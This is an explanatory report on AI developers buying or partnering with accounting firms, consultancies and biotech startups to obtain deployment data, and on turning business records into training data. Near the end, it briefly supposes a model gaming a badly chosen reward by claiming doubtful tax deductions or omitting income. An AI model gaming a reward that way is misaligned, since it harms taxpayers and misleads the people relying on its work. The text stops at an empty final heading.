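# Vertical integration into industries as a route to AI data dominance

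## Vertical integration and deployment data: the basic ideas

A firm is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production, as when a brewery owns pubs or a carmaker makes its own steel. In artificial intelligence (AI), the stages run from chips and data centres, through model training, to products that contain the model and businesses that use those products. Most developers have made their money in the middle of this chain, by training models and selling access to them. Since 2025 some have also bought or helped to run businesses later in the chain, in software, professional services and drug development.

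Data are one reason for an AI developer to integrate vertically into an industry. A business that works with AI accumulates records of that work, and the developer can train its next model on them. If the records are useful and rivals cannot get similar ones, the model improves, and the business grows and produces more records. Whether this happens in practice, and whether the resulting lead lasts, matters for competition policy and for how much power a few AI companies may gain.

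### Three meanings of vertical integration

People use "vertical integration" for three arrangements: owning the inputs to a model, owning applications that contain it, and owning businesses that use AI to serve their own clients. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) distinguish upstream from downstream integration. Upstream integration joins a developer to its suppliers, mainly of computing power and data. Google, which designs its own AI chips, is an example. Downstream integration joins the developer to firms that use the model to make or distribute final goods and services, as when Google and Microsoft put their models into office software.

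For questions about data, the downstream half should be split again, into applications and businesses that use AI. An application is a product that other people use to do their work, while a business that uses AI does the work itself. An accounting firm, for example, employs the accountants, keeps the clients and is responsible for mistakes. The owner of a tax program can see what customers do inside the program, within the terms they have accepted. The owner of an accounting firm can also see what happens before staff open the program and after they close it, and can change how they work. From here on, this report covers applications and AI-using businesses. It leaves out chips and data centres because, although they determine who can train a large model at all, owning them yields no records of how people do their work, such as how an accountant fixed a return.

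Such a purchase is upstream as well as downstream integration, because an accounting firm is both a customer for the model and a source of data for training it. The usual benefits and dangers of vertical integration therefore arise on both sides. The benefits Korinek and Vipra list include lower prices, because one firm adds one markup where two firms would add two, and less risk that either side exploits the other's specialised investments. The dangers they list include foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, and fewer independent firms trying out new ideas.

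### What one tax return leaves behind

Deployment data are the records made when an AI system does real work: the inputs, the system's actions, people's corrections and the results. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) call industries such as robotics and logistics "learning-by-deploying" because each unit in use produces both output and data that improve the next generation. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) had already noted, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, that valuable information comes from research and also as a by-product of ordinary business.

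Deployment data differ from archived data. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) distinguishes between the data a firm has stored, its control over who may use data, and the feedback that deployed systems generate. Old tax returns, for example, are stored data. They show the figures that accountants filed, but not what a model would have proposed or where a person would have overruled it.

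*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a working case, Tax AI, which engineers from OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Thrive Holdings owns and operates businesses like Crete. Its founder, Thrive Capital, is a major investor in OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings*. Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in its first season. The table follows a hypothetical one, from a client who lets out a house. Its last column assumes a firm that buys access to a model from an outside supplier and sends the model only what it needs to answer.

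| Step | What the accounting firm can record | What reaches the outside supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The client hands over papers | Handwritten notes, emails, spreadsheets, last year's documents | The parts that the firm's software puts into a request |
| The model reads them | Each proposed value, with a citation to its source | The proposed values |
| Software enters the values in the tax program | Which value went into which field | Nothing, unless this step also calls the model |
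| An accountant reviews the draft | Every change, and the reason if the firm asks for one | Nothing |
| The firm files the return | The final figures | Nothing |
| The tax authority replies | Acceptance, or rejection with an error message | Nothing |
| The tax authority looks more closely | Any correction to the refund | Nothing |

The supplier usually can't train even on the parts that do reach it. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises business customers, including those who call its models from their own software, that they own their inputs and outputs and that it does not use them to train or improve its models by default. Customers may still agree to share their data, but accountants have a reason to keep the protective terms. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* reports that in June 2026 the US tax authority's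 office for professional conduct told firms to use only secure, enterprise-approved AI systems for client data.

The bottom rows of the table contain what AI engineers call labels. An outcome label records how a piece of work turned out, and a developer can use it to score a model. The US tax authority, the IRS, supplies one within 24 hours of receiving an electronic return. It either accepts the return or rejects it, giving the number of the rule that the return broke and, where appropriate, the value at fault. This label is objective and easy to obtain, but shallow. TurboTax's *What does Accepted mean?* explains that "accepted" means the return passed an initial inspection, for such things as a correct Social Security number, so a return with the wrong rental income can still be accepted.

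The accountant's correction is a much more informative label, but a noisy one. A difference between the draft and the filed return may mean that the model misread a document, but it may equally reflect the accountant's preference, a figure carried forward from the previous year or a change made elsewhere in the process. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore had to group repeated corrections and ask practitioners which ones mattered. In their example, the system keeps missing the "fair rental days" field, which accountants reliably fill in. Engineers turn such a pattern into a test, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, looks for the cause and proposes a fix. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right; six weeks later, 86% did. These are the companies' own figures, and they do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of ordinary engineering work in a product's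 first weeks.

Owning the firm does not make all of this data available for training. Section 7216 of the US tax code restricts what a tax preparer may do with client information, and disclosing it to a parent company or subsidiary requires the taxpayer's consent, according to The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216*. Aggregating the data does not easily avoid these restrictions, because regulations that the Treasury and the IRS issued in 2008 also count statistical compilations as tax return information.

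### Why buy the firm and not just the data

A developer that wants the records could offer to pay for them. Economists have two standard explanations of why such a sale might fail.

Arrow's information paradox is that, in his words, information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for nothing. Buyers who cannot inspect information first may value it at the average for its class. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a game theory paper, points out that sellers of the best information do badly at an average price and leave the market. A developer that buys the whole firm avoids negotiating over each dataset, but it still has to guess what the data are worth when it bids.

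Arrow allowed that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps property rights over the use of the information. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can often tell in advance whether information is relevant, and that the real doubt is whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) presents a technical answer, a simulated marketplace in which AI agents inspect information for a buyer and forget whatever they do not buy. Inspection led to better results. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends this with a working server on which the inspecting agent can consult the market again before it decides.

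The paradox was probably never very strong for deployment data. A firm with 7,000 returns can show a developer 100 of them, anonymised, and the developer can test how much they help without acquiring the other 6,900. The seller's problem in Arrow's argument is harder to solve. Anyone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost, and an accounting firm that hands over its records has no easy way to check which models a developer later trains on them.

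The other explanation concerns decisions that a contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that the parties have not settled by contract. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and the book then sells well. If the contract doesn't cover a further print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. Their other example involves something close to data, an insurance agent's client list, which the agent owns only if they are independent rather than an employee.

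Their model has two dates. At the first, the manager of each firm i makes an investment aᵢ, such as effort in building up the business, which no court could verify. At the second, someone must decide how each firm's assets are used, and these decisions are q₁ and q₂. Manager i receives a benefit Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)], where φᵢ is the combined effect of the two decisions on that manager. The decisions are too complex to write into the first contract, so each firm's owner makes the decision about its assets. Once circumstances are clear the parties can bargain, and in the model they always reach an efficient decision. But ownership affects how they split the gain, and managers anticipate the split when they choose how much to invest. Firm 1 should therefore buy firm 2 when gaining control increases the productivity of firm 1's management by more than losing control reduces the productivity of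 firm 2's.

In the tax case, q₂ would include what the accountants write down. Early versions of Tax AI let accountants correct a value but did not capture enough context to show why they had done so. The engineers later redesigned the workflow to record what the system proposed, what the accountant changed and what went into the filed return. A data contract signed on the first day is very unlikely to have listed those fields. An independent accounting firm could have refused the extra record-keeping or charged for it, and a developer that expected this would have put less effort into the system.

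An owner is also free to run experiments. It can send half of the rental returns through a new version and half through the old one, or have two accountants prepare the same return to learn how often experts disagree. An outside supplier would need the customer's agreement for each experiment, and a firm with filing deadlines has little reason to agree.

Grossman and Hart put equal emphasis on the drawbacks of integration. An owner cannot promise to interfere only when it is useful, because ownership carries the rights that nobody could specify beforehand. The partner who built the firm may then put less into it. In accounting, this could damage the data directly, since the value of a correction depends on how carefully it is made. Grossman and Hart also assume that integration by itself makes nothing new observable, because an outsider with the right contract could order any audit that an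 owner could. In a footnote, they concede that the right to audit may sometimes be one of the rights the contract leaves unspecified, which go to the owner. If so, the owner's advantage is not having to know in advance what to ask for.

### The case for a licence

Data are non-rival, meaning that many parties can use them at once without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, conclude that society may gain when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard data for fear that a newcomer will displace them. *Consumers should own their data*, their column for general readers, applies this to the driving records of Tesla cars, where exclusive rights hold back the competition that would spur innovation.

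Licensing a firm's records can be much cheaper for a developer than buying the firm, because the developer does not take on the payroll, leases or liability for mistakes. Radsch recounts that Reddit, the discussion site, sold access to its users' posts to both OpenAI and Google, and observes that such licences extend a developer's control without formal vertical integration. A developer can also partner with a firm instead of buying it. OpenAI is building finance and tax agents with the accounting firm PwC, and the two are testing a purchasing agent in OpenAI's own finance department, so a developer can experiment on its own operations too.

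However, a developer's rivals can buy the same data under a shared licence. If the accounting firm's records are worth 10 in training to each of three developers, a seller who can charge each of them the full value earns 30. A developer that wants sole use must therefore offer at least 30, which is worthwhile only if shutting out the other two is worth at least 20 to it. Buying the firm does not avoid this cost, because an owner that keeps the records to itself gives up the 20 it could have earned by licensing them to the others. On this reasoning, ownership makes most sense where exclusivity is very valuable, or where the data do not exist yet and somebody has to reorganise the work to produce them.

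### The claim as a chain of four links

The argument that owning industries leads to data dominance can be set out as follows:

1. Ownership of a business yields data that other developers lack.
2. Those data improve the owner's models.
3. The improvement wins the owner more business, and with it more data.
4. Rivals cannot catch up.

Each statement can be true while the next is false. Crete's corrections are hard for an outsider to obtain, which supports the claim about exclusive data, within the limits that tax law sets. The claim about better models has weaker support. Srinivasan and colleagues describe changes to the software around the model, such as the rules for extracting fields and matching them to the tax program. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats such know-how as making the model cheaper to adapt to one use without changing its general capability. Korinek and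 Vipra (2024) likewise judged that user data were not the main source of gains in model quality.

The tax project's evidence about winning business is that throughput rose by about 50% and that one senior accountant cut her preparation time from 180 hours to 15, then used part of the time saved to take on new clients. This is a reason to expect growth at Crete, but it does not show that clients left other firms, let alone that they left because of better data.

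The claim about rivals is the most demanding. A durable advantage here means a lead that rivals spending comparable sums cannot close within a few model generations. General leads in AI have fallen well short of that standard. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model, but by November 2024, by Korinek and Vipra's count, 16 developers had produced something better than the original version. Those rivals could use much the same public text as OpenAI, but they could not have used an accounting firm's corrections. The case for buying the firm depends on how much exclusive access to those corrections is worth.

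## How AI developers have entered other industries since 2025

AI developers have so far bought very few ordinary service businesses, such as accounting firms. Most of their purchases are consultancies that install AI for other companies, or small makers of software and research tools. The best-known group of ordinary service businesses belongs to Thrive Holdings, in which OpenAI has only a minority stake.

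### Service ventures

In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a company that competes with consultants. Such companies send "forward deployed engineers" to work inside a client and rebuild parts of its business around AI. The data-analysis company Palantir has long worked this way, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

Anthropic announced its venture first, on 4 May. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company a week later (OpenAI, 2026). In July, Anthropic, the investment firm Blackstone and the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman, a founding partner, jointly announced the launch of Anthropic's venture under the name Ode with Anthropic (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). The breakdown of Ode's capital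 below comes from Kaohoon International's *Anthropic and Wall Street Titans Launch $1.5 Billion AI Service Venture*.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 11 May 2026 | 4 May 2026, launched 15 July |
| Starting capital | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Developer's position | OpenAI is the majority owner and has control | Anthropic put in $300 million; Ode is a standalone company |
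| Other investors | TPG (lead), Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield and others, including the consultancy McKinsey | Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman ($300 million each), Goldman Sachs ($150 million) and others |
| Consultancies bought | Tomoro, Northslope | Fractional AI, Casper Studios |
| Terms on training with clients' data | Not public | Not public |

Both ventures have grown by buying engineers. Tomoro brought about 150, along with clients such as the supermarket chain Tesco. OpenAI announced the Northslope deal on 8 July 2026 without giving a price, and regulators still had to approve it. Axios put the combined staff in the hundreds. Ode bought Casper Studios in August, its second consultancy purchase since May, also without giving a price, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*. Casper had about a dozen technical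 consultants, according to The State of AI, a news site relaying a report in The Information. A consultancy of that size consists mostly of its staff and their contacts, and the records of its client work largely belong to the clients.

The two developers have different degrees of control over their ventures. OpenAI can decide what the Deployment Company does, except where its agreements with investors settle the matter. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each supplied a fifth of Ode's capital, though Anthropic's share of the votes may differ from its share of the capital. Neither developer owns the clients, so each client still decides what its staff record and who may see it, unless it has agreed otherwise by contract.

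OpenAI says its engineers will connect its models to each client's data, tools and business processes. This gives the engineers access to the data for that work, but the access does not by itself include a right to train models on the data. OpenAI promises not to train on business data by default, and the launch announcement contains no exception for the Deployment Company's clients.

The engineers can still carry knowledge from one client to the next. OpenAI expects the venture to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. Zhao Ying (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives an example. The Spanish bank BBVA, also an investor in the venture, had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which a group of AI agents checks the output of other agents,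 and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The engineer could use that design at another bank without taking any loan records from BBVA, and so could a rival's engineer once the design is known.

These ventures could reach many businesses. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000, by OpenAI's count. In July, however, the company was still choosing its first clients, according to Zhao.

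### Thrive Holdings

Thrive Holdings, which the investment firm Thrive Capital set up in 2025, owns the businesses it works on. It is a roll-up, a company that buys many small firms in one trade and combines them. Reuters' *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Crete, a Thrive-backed accounting network, planned to spend more than $500 million on US accounting firms over two years.

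By August 2026 Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses, according to The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for*. More than 50 were accounting firms, in a group called Current, and about 20 were IT support companies, in a group called Shield. That month Thrive Holdings raised over $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, in a round led by SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter Capital. It had previously relied on about $1 billion from Thrive Capital's backers.

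Reports disagree about how Crete and Current are related. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) describes Current, with 48 firms, and Crete, with more than 30, as separate platforms. But The Next Web credits Current with the same 7,000 tax returns that Srinivasan and colleagues describe at Crete, so Current may be Crete's newer name.

#### OpenAI's stake

OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025. It is a minority stake, and neither company disclosed its size, according to GMX's *OpenAI adds to circular deals by taking stake in Thrive Holdings*. OpenAI paid no cash for the shares. It provides a dedicated research team and other resources instead, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025).

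Besides the shares, OpenAI gains insights from seeing its models tested and refined in real businesses, according to Anuj Mehndiratta, who oversees Thrive Holdings. He told Lamba and Hu that these insights can inform OpenAI's broader research. "Insights" could mean anything from an engineer's notes on where a model fails to a full set of corrected tax returns. The companies have not published terms that specify what OpenAI receives.

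The published terms favour Thrive Holdings. It owns the intellectual property and products from the joint work, and it may use other developers' models, including open-source ones. OpenAI therefore has privileged access to these businesses but, as far as is known, no right to keep rivals out, which weakens the claim that its data are exclusive. Thrive Holdings still has a reason to favour OpenAI, because its parent, Thrive Capital, has several billion dollars in OpenAI and would lose if a competitor benefited greatly from the accountants' corrections. SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI.

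#### The performance figures

Thrive Holdings says its tax system drafts returns with 98% accuracy and cuts preparation time by more than 30%, and that Shield's tools resolve help-desk requests 36 times faster. The Next Web, which lists these results, points out that no auditor has checked them and no baselines have been published.

PYMNTS reports "up to 98% data-entry accuracy", and Srinivasan and colleagues wrote "up to 97%" in May, so both numbers seem to describe the best results and not the average. If the figure is a share of fields, a tax return with 150 fields would still contain three errors at 98%. Srinivasan and colleagues also score the system by comparing its draft with the return that the firm filed, so a mistake that the accountant failed to notice would count as correct. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 98% is an improvement without knowing the error rate of accountants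 who enter the same data by hand.

The 36-fold figure is even harder to interpret. In February 2026, Shield said its products had cut the median time to resolve several tasks by more than half, according to Pulse 2.0's *Shield Lands $100 Million From Thrive Holdings*. The two claims probably cover different tasks, though the tools may instead have improved enormously in six months. If users once waited 36 minutes for a technician to reset a password and software now does it in one, that is a 36-fold gain, but it is little evidence of how well the software would handle a failing server.

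The claim that preparation time fell by about a third is the most believable of these, since it is modest and close to what Srinivasan and colleagues reported for the pilot. They say data entry for a fairly complex return can take eight hours, but they do not give the average time per return before and after, or explain how the firms in the pilot differed from those outside it.

#### Beyond accounting

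Thrive Holdings plans to use part of the new money to enter a third line of business, handling permits, inspections and compliance paperwork for data centres, factories, power plants and similar projects. Ownership would give it less control here than in accounting, because it can change how an accounting firm prepares a tax return, but public officials decide whether to grant a permit. Thrive would see the outcomes of its own applications but little of the reasoning behind them.

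Roll-ups do not need an AI developer among their owners. Dwelly, a London startup, has raised $263 million since February 2026 to buy British rental agencies, and PYMNTS reports that the company manages more than 15,000 properties. Dwelly's main claim is that one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. An independent roll-up could in principle offer its records to whichever developer pays most, or to several at once.

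### Biotech and software purchases

In drug development, AI developers have bought small technology companies. The highest known price is for Coefficient Bio, which Anthropic acquired in April 2026, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. Neither company had confirmed that figure when Fierce Biotech published *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*.

Anthropic almost certainly bought Coefficient Bio for its people. Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, who were to join Anthropic's healthcare team, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. The $400 million price was therefore more than $40 million per employee. Chowdhry's *Anthropic Acquired Coefficient Bio In A $400 Million Deal (Report)* adds that the company was less than a year old and had no publicly disclosed product or revenue, and that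 its founding team included researchers from the computational drug discovery unit of Genentech, a large biotech firm. A company that young is unlikely to have a large archive of experimental results.

OpenAI announced its purchase of Orchestra Bio, including the company's product and team, on 20 October 2026. Orchestra makes AI agents that monitor studies, track development timelines and look for likely delays. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that OpenAI is adding them to Rosalind, its set of models and tools for life scientists. The price is not public. Such software handles sensitive information about drug programmes, but the information comes from pharmaceutical companies, which have strong reasons to restrict how a supplier uses it.

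In a third deal, in January 2026, OpenAI bought Torch, a startup whose software combines health data from different places, for a reported $60 million (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI Acquires Healthcare Tech Platform Torch for $60M*). All of Torch's staff joined OpenAI. OpenAI acquired a tool for combining records, though the deal sounds more like a purchase of data than the previous two. Owning the tool does not by itself give OpenAI ownership of the records or patients' permission to train on them.

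None of the three companies develops its own medicines. A developer that owned a drug company would see which compounds failed and why, information that firms often keep to themselves. But it would wait a long time for the final result. OpenAI says a new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas the tax authority accepts or rejects a return within a day. Laboratory experiments produce results sooner, and a developer can run them without buying a company. Mills notes that Anthropic announced its own biological research lab in September 2026.

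Developers have also bought software companies. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Pierre Computer Company, whose tools for browsing and comparing code were already part of the Codex app. OpenAI was buying a product close to its existing business. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, is a much stronger example of a developer buying a source of data.

### How much of a sector anyone owns

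No AI developer owns a whole sector, or anything close to one. Accounting is the best place to check, because Thrive Holdings has gone furthest there. Current has just over 2,000 professionals, by The Next Web's account. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of accountants and auditors in the country at roughly 1.5 million. The share is therefore:

2,000 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 0.13%

This is about one in 750. The comparison is rough, since some of Current's professionals may not be accountants and many American accountants work in the finance departments of ordinary companies. If only a quarter of the 1.5 million work for accounting firms, Current's share of that group would be about 0.5%. If Crete is separate and its 30 firms have about 40 people each, like Current's, the combined share would still be below 1%.

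OpenAI's position is weaker than these percentages suggest because it owns only part of Thrive Holdings. Thrive's share is also small enough that a rival wanting accountants' corrections could buy or work with some of the many firms Thrive doesn't own. This would change only if one owner bought most of the firms in a trade, or if the few firms it owned did work that others could not easily repeat. Even with a small share, a few thousand carefully corrected tax returns may be enough to improve a system at some tasks.

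### Revenue and data as motives

Most of the reasons developers and reporters give for these deals concern revenue. Axios says the Deployment Company exists because the leading models are becoming more alike, which makes it harder to win customers on quality alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business* goes further, concluding that selling the model no longer pays. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, Hornstein reports that Ode bought Casper as it sought to speed up Claude's growth among businesses.

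OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" on its discoveries (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. Such a deal would pay OpenAI even if it never trained on the drug company's results.

Thrive Holdings is the clear exception. In the notice announcing the stake (OpenAI, 2025), Thrive Holdings' chief executive, Joshua Kushner, said that the businesses it acquires offer "real-world data that can help improve models on specific tasks and capabilities". In a press release from Shield Technology Partners, Thrive Holdings says that buying established businesses lets it develop AI models that are specific to particular trades and can keep improving. Revenue also matters to Thrive Holdings. As the owner, it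 keeps the profit from faster work, whereas a consultancy could only charge a fee.

A consultancy that wants access to a bank's systems has good reason not to advertise an interest in training on the data in them, so the lack of a stated data motive at the Deployment Company and Ode is weak evidence that they don't have one. Kushner, by contrast, had an incentive to emphasise data, because a story about data that improve models is attractive to investors. But Mehndiratta also gave Lamba and Hu a practical reason for the partnership. Thrive had tried off-the-shelf AI on its firms' more specialised work and found that it wasn't good enough. The joint project therefore relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores, with feedback from the firms' own experts.

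## How a working business is turned into training data

An accounting firm's files are of little use for training until someone records the work in enough detail, removes what the developer may not use, and finds out which actions led to good results. The developer can then train a model on the good examples, have it practise on scored tasks, test it, and use it in the business, where it produces new records. Most of the material is lost in the process, and reliable judgments of how each piece of work turned out are the scarcest part.

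### Recording the work

The first step is to record people's ordinary work in a log of documents, screens and actions. Tax AI, the system at the Crete accounting firms, keeps such a log inside a single product. Meta tried to record far more. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company announced software for US employees' computers that would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. A spokesperson said that models built to help with everyday tasks on computers "need real examples of how people actually use them". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, foresaw AI agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

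Meta's Model Capability Initiative collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). One employee found code changes, visited web addresses and copied text in the log files. She concluded in a post that Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address its specific claims.

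Even a log this broad can show only that an accountant changed a figure after a ten-minute phone call, not what the client said. Collecting everything also uses a lot of bandwidth, and some Meta employees complained that the software had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

### Removing personal and client data

The next step should remove names, account numbers and passwords from the raw log. Software can find a Social Security number by its pattern, but it has more trouble with a note about "my brother's bakery", which may identify a client to anyone who knows the town.

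Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and that it "dissociated" the records from employees' identities. As a result, nobody could look up or delete a particular person's records, though a chat message may still contain names. But on 18 June 2026 Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the collected data. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, reports that an internal list of the affected records included private conversations and data on staff performance. Meta's first fix did not work, and the company paused the programme. It said it had no indication at that time of improper access.

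Employees had objected from the start. Bosworth had told them they could not opt out on a work laptop. After more than 1,500 signed a petition, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that it would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data. The episode shows how quickly a large employer can collect such records, but provides no evidence that they improve a model.

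Thorough cleaning also makes the later steps harder. If a tax authority sends a letter questioning a return two years after filing, the firm can match it to the model's original draft only if it has kept some link between them. The firm can replace the client's name with a code and store the key elsewhere, but anyone who obtains the key can identify the client. Cleaning can also remove the reason for a correction. For example, a change to the state tax may look arbitrary without the address of a rental property.

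### Matching actions to outcomes

The next step is to join the cleaned log to results, so that actions are labeled with their outcomes. A business loses most of its potential training data at this step. To illustrate, we can assume a hypothetical firm files 10,000 individual US tax returns a year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits 4 in 1,000 returns, roughly the US rate in recent years, and sends a letter for 2 in 100 because a figure does not match what an employer or bank reported. The firm also pays a second accountant to prepare 500 randomly chosen returns again without seeing the first version.

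| Source of the label | Returns | Typical wait | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS accepts or rejects the filing | 10,000 | Up to 24 hours | Whether the form passes basic checks |
| The accountant finalises the draft | 10,000 | Days or weeks | What one responsible professional was willing to file |
| A second accountant repeats the work | 500 | Weeks | Whether two experts agree |
| The IRS reports a mismatch | 200 | Often more than a year | Usually one or two figures |
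| The IRS audits the return | 40 | Months to about three years | The items in dispute |

If a label is reliable only when someone other than the preparer has checked the substance of the return, 740 returns (7.4%) have reliable labels, ignoring overlaps. Only 240 of these labels come from outside the firm, and most of those 240 arrive after the developer has probably released several new models. The IRS also selects many returns for audit because something looks wrong, so audited returns are not typical. For most of the other returns, hearing nothing for three years shows little more than that nobody checked them.

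The accountant's own corrections are much more plentiful. If each return has 150 fields and 3% of them differ between the draft and the filed version, a firm that files 10,000 returns in a season gets 45,000 differences. Tax AI's engineers had to sort through this kind of noisy data. The 500 repeated returns would help them estimate how much noise there is. At eight hours each, those returns would take 4,000 hours, or about two accountants working full time for a year.

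### Training on good examples

Supervised training uses pairs of an input and the answer a model should have given, and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. Business records rarely contain clean pairs. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a way to make them from users' edits. They tested it on CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it daily, averaging 273 requests each.

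Dong and colleagues distinguish the situation before the model acts (C₀), the model's proposal (C₁) and the work as the user finally leaves it (C_N). They assume that users who are responsible for the result will keep editing until it is right, so they treat C_N as what the model should have proposed.

When CodeBuddy receives a request, the system records the code before the cursor (the prefix) and after it (the suffix). Suppose the model proposes a line that multiplies price by quantity, and the programmer adds a discount and then opens another file. Once the programmer leaves the section between the prefix and suffix, or changes the code around it, the system treats that section as finished and saves the code it now contains. A second language model trims this code to what the programmer needed at the moment of the request, perhaps a single line. Further checks discard invalid code, passwords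 and contradictory examples. For every ten or so of these examples, the engineers also include one in which the model should suggest nothing.

Training then minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(cₜ | prefix, suffix, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the successive pieces of the trimmed C_N. The loss L is high when the model gives a low probability to the code that the programmer ended up with. The rejected proposal C₁ does not appear in the formula, so the model learns where users arrived and nothing about how they got there.

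Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code that came from the AI rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Some of the larger gain may have come from showing fewer low-confidence suggestions, which raises the acceptance rate even if the AI contributes no more code. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and the engineers kept revising how they extracted and filtered the data during those months, so the gain is partly due to their getting better at that work.

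The new model also did better than its predecessor among users outside Tencent, with an acceptance rate of 37.6% compared with 25.0%. This is the result that matters most to a developer thinking of buying a business, because the records of one company's staff apparently improved the product for people outside the company, which is across-user learning.

The main training set held only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the roughly 2.7 million requests that Tencent Cloud's programmers generated each day. In a separate test on Python code, performance kept improving, with some exceptions, as the set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. However, the test measured how closely the model's text resembled a reference answer, and code that resembles the right answer may still not run. Dong and colleagues call such data a "strategic moat" because a better model should attract more users and so more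 corrections, though their experiment did not measure whether it did. By their figures, a competitor with far fewer users could collect 50,000 examples within weeks.

The method can also teach bad habits. A programmer with a deadline may leave a quick fix in place, and the system will treat it as the right answer.

### Practising against a score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the better ones more likely. Each task therefore needs the original materials, the necessary tools and a way to score any result, not just an answer to copy. In the announcement of OpenAI's stake, Kushner called Thrive Holdings' businesses "the right reward systems", presumably with this in mind.

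In software, few records become such tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public archives. The project kept those with a clear problem description and tests, then rebuilt each program and ran the tests before and after the change. At least one test had to fail beforehand, every failing test had to pass afterwards, and nothing that had worked could break. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model, so even a yield this low can be enough.

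Most business outcomes are harder to use because they apply only to what people did. If a customer is satisfied after a technician resets a password, the developer still doesn't know how the customer would have reacted to a different repair. The acceptance of a tax return has the same limitation. Audits are more useful because any new attempt at the return can be checked against the corrected figures. For most other work, the developer needs experts to write a marking scheme. AI companies hire contractors to design tasks, write solutions and define the scores, typically for at least three months, according to Kourabi and Patel. An AI company that owns a business can give this work to its own staff.

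A badly chosen score teaches the model the wrong behavior. A model rewarded for larger refunds would learn to claim doubtful deductions, and one rewarded only when the IRS accepts the return could leave out income entirely.

### Testing and redeployment

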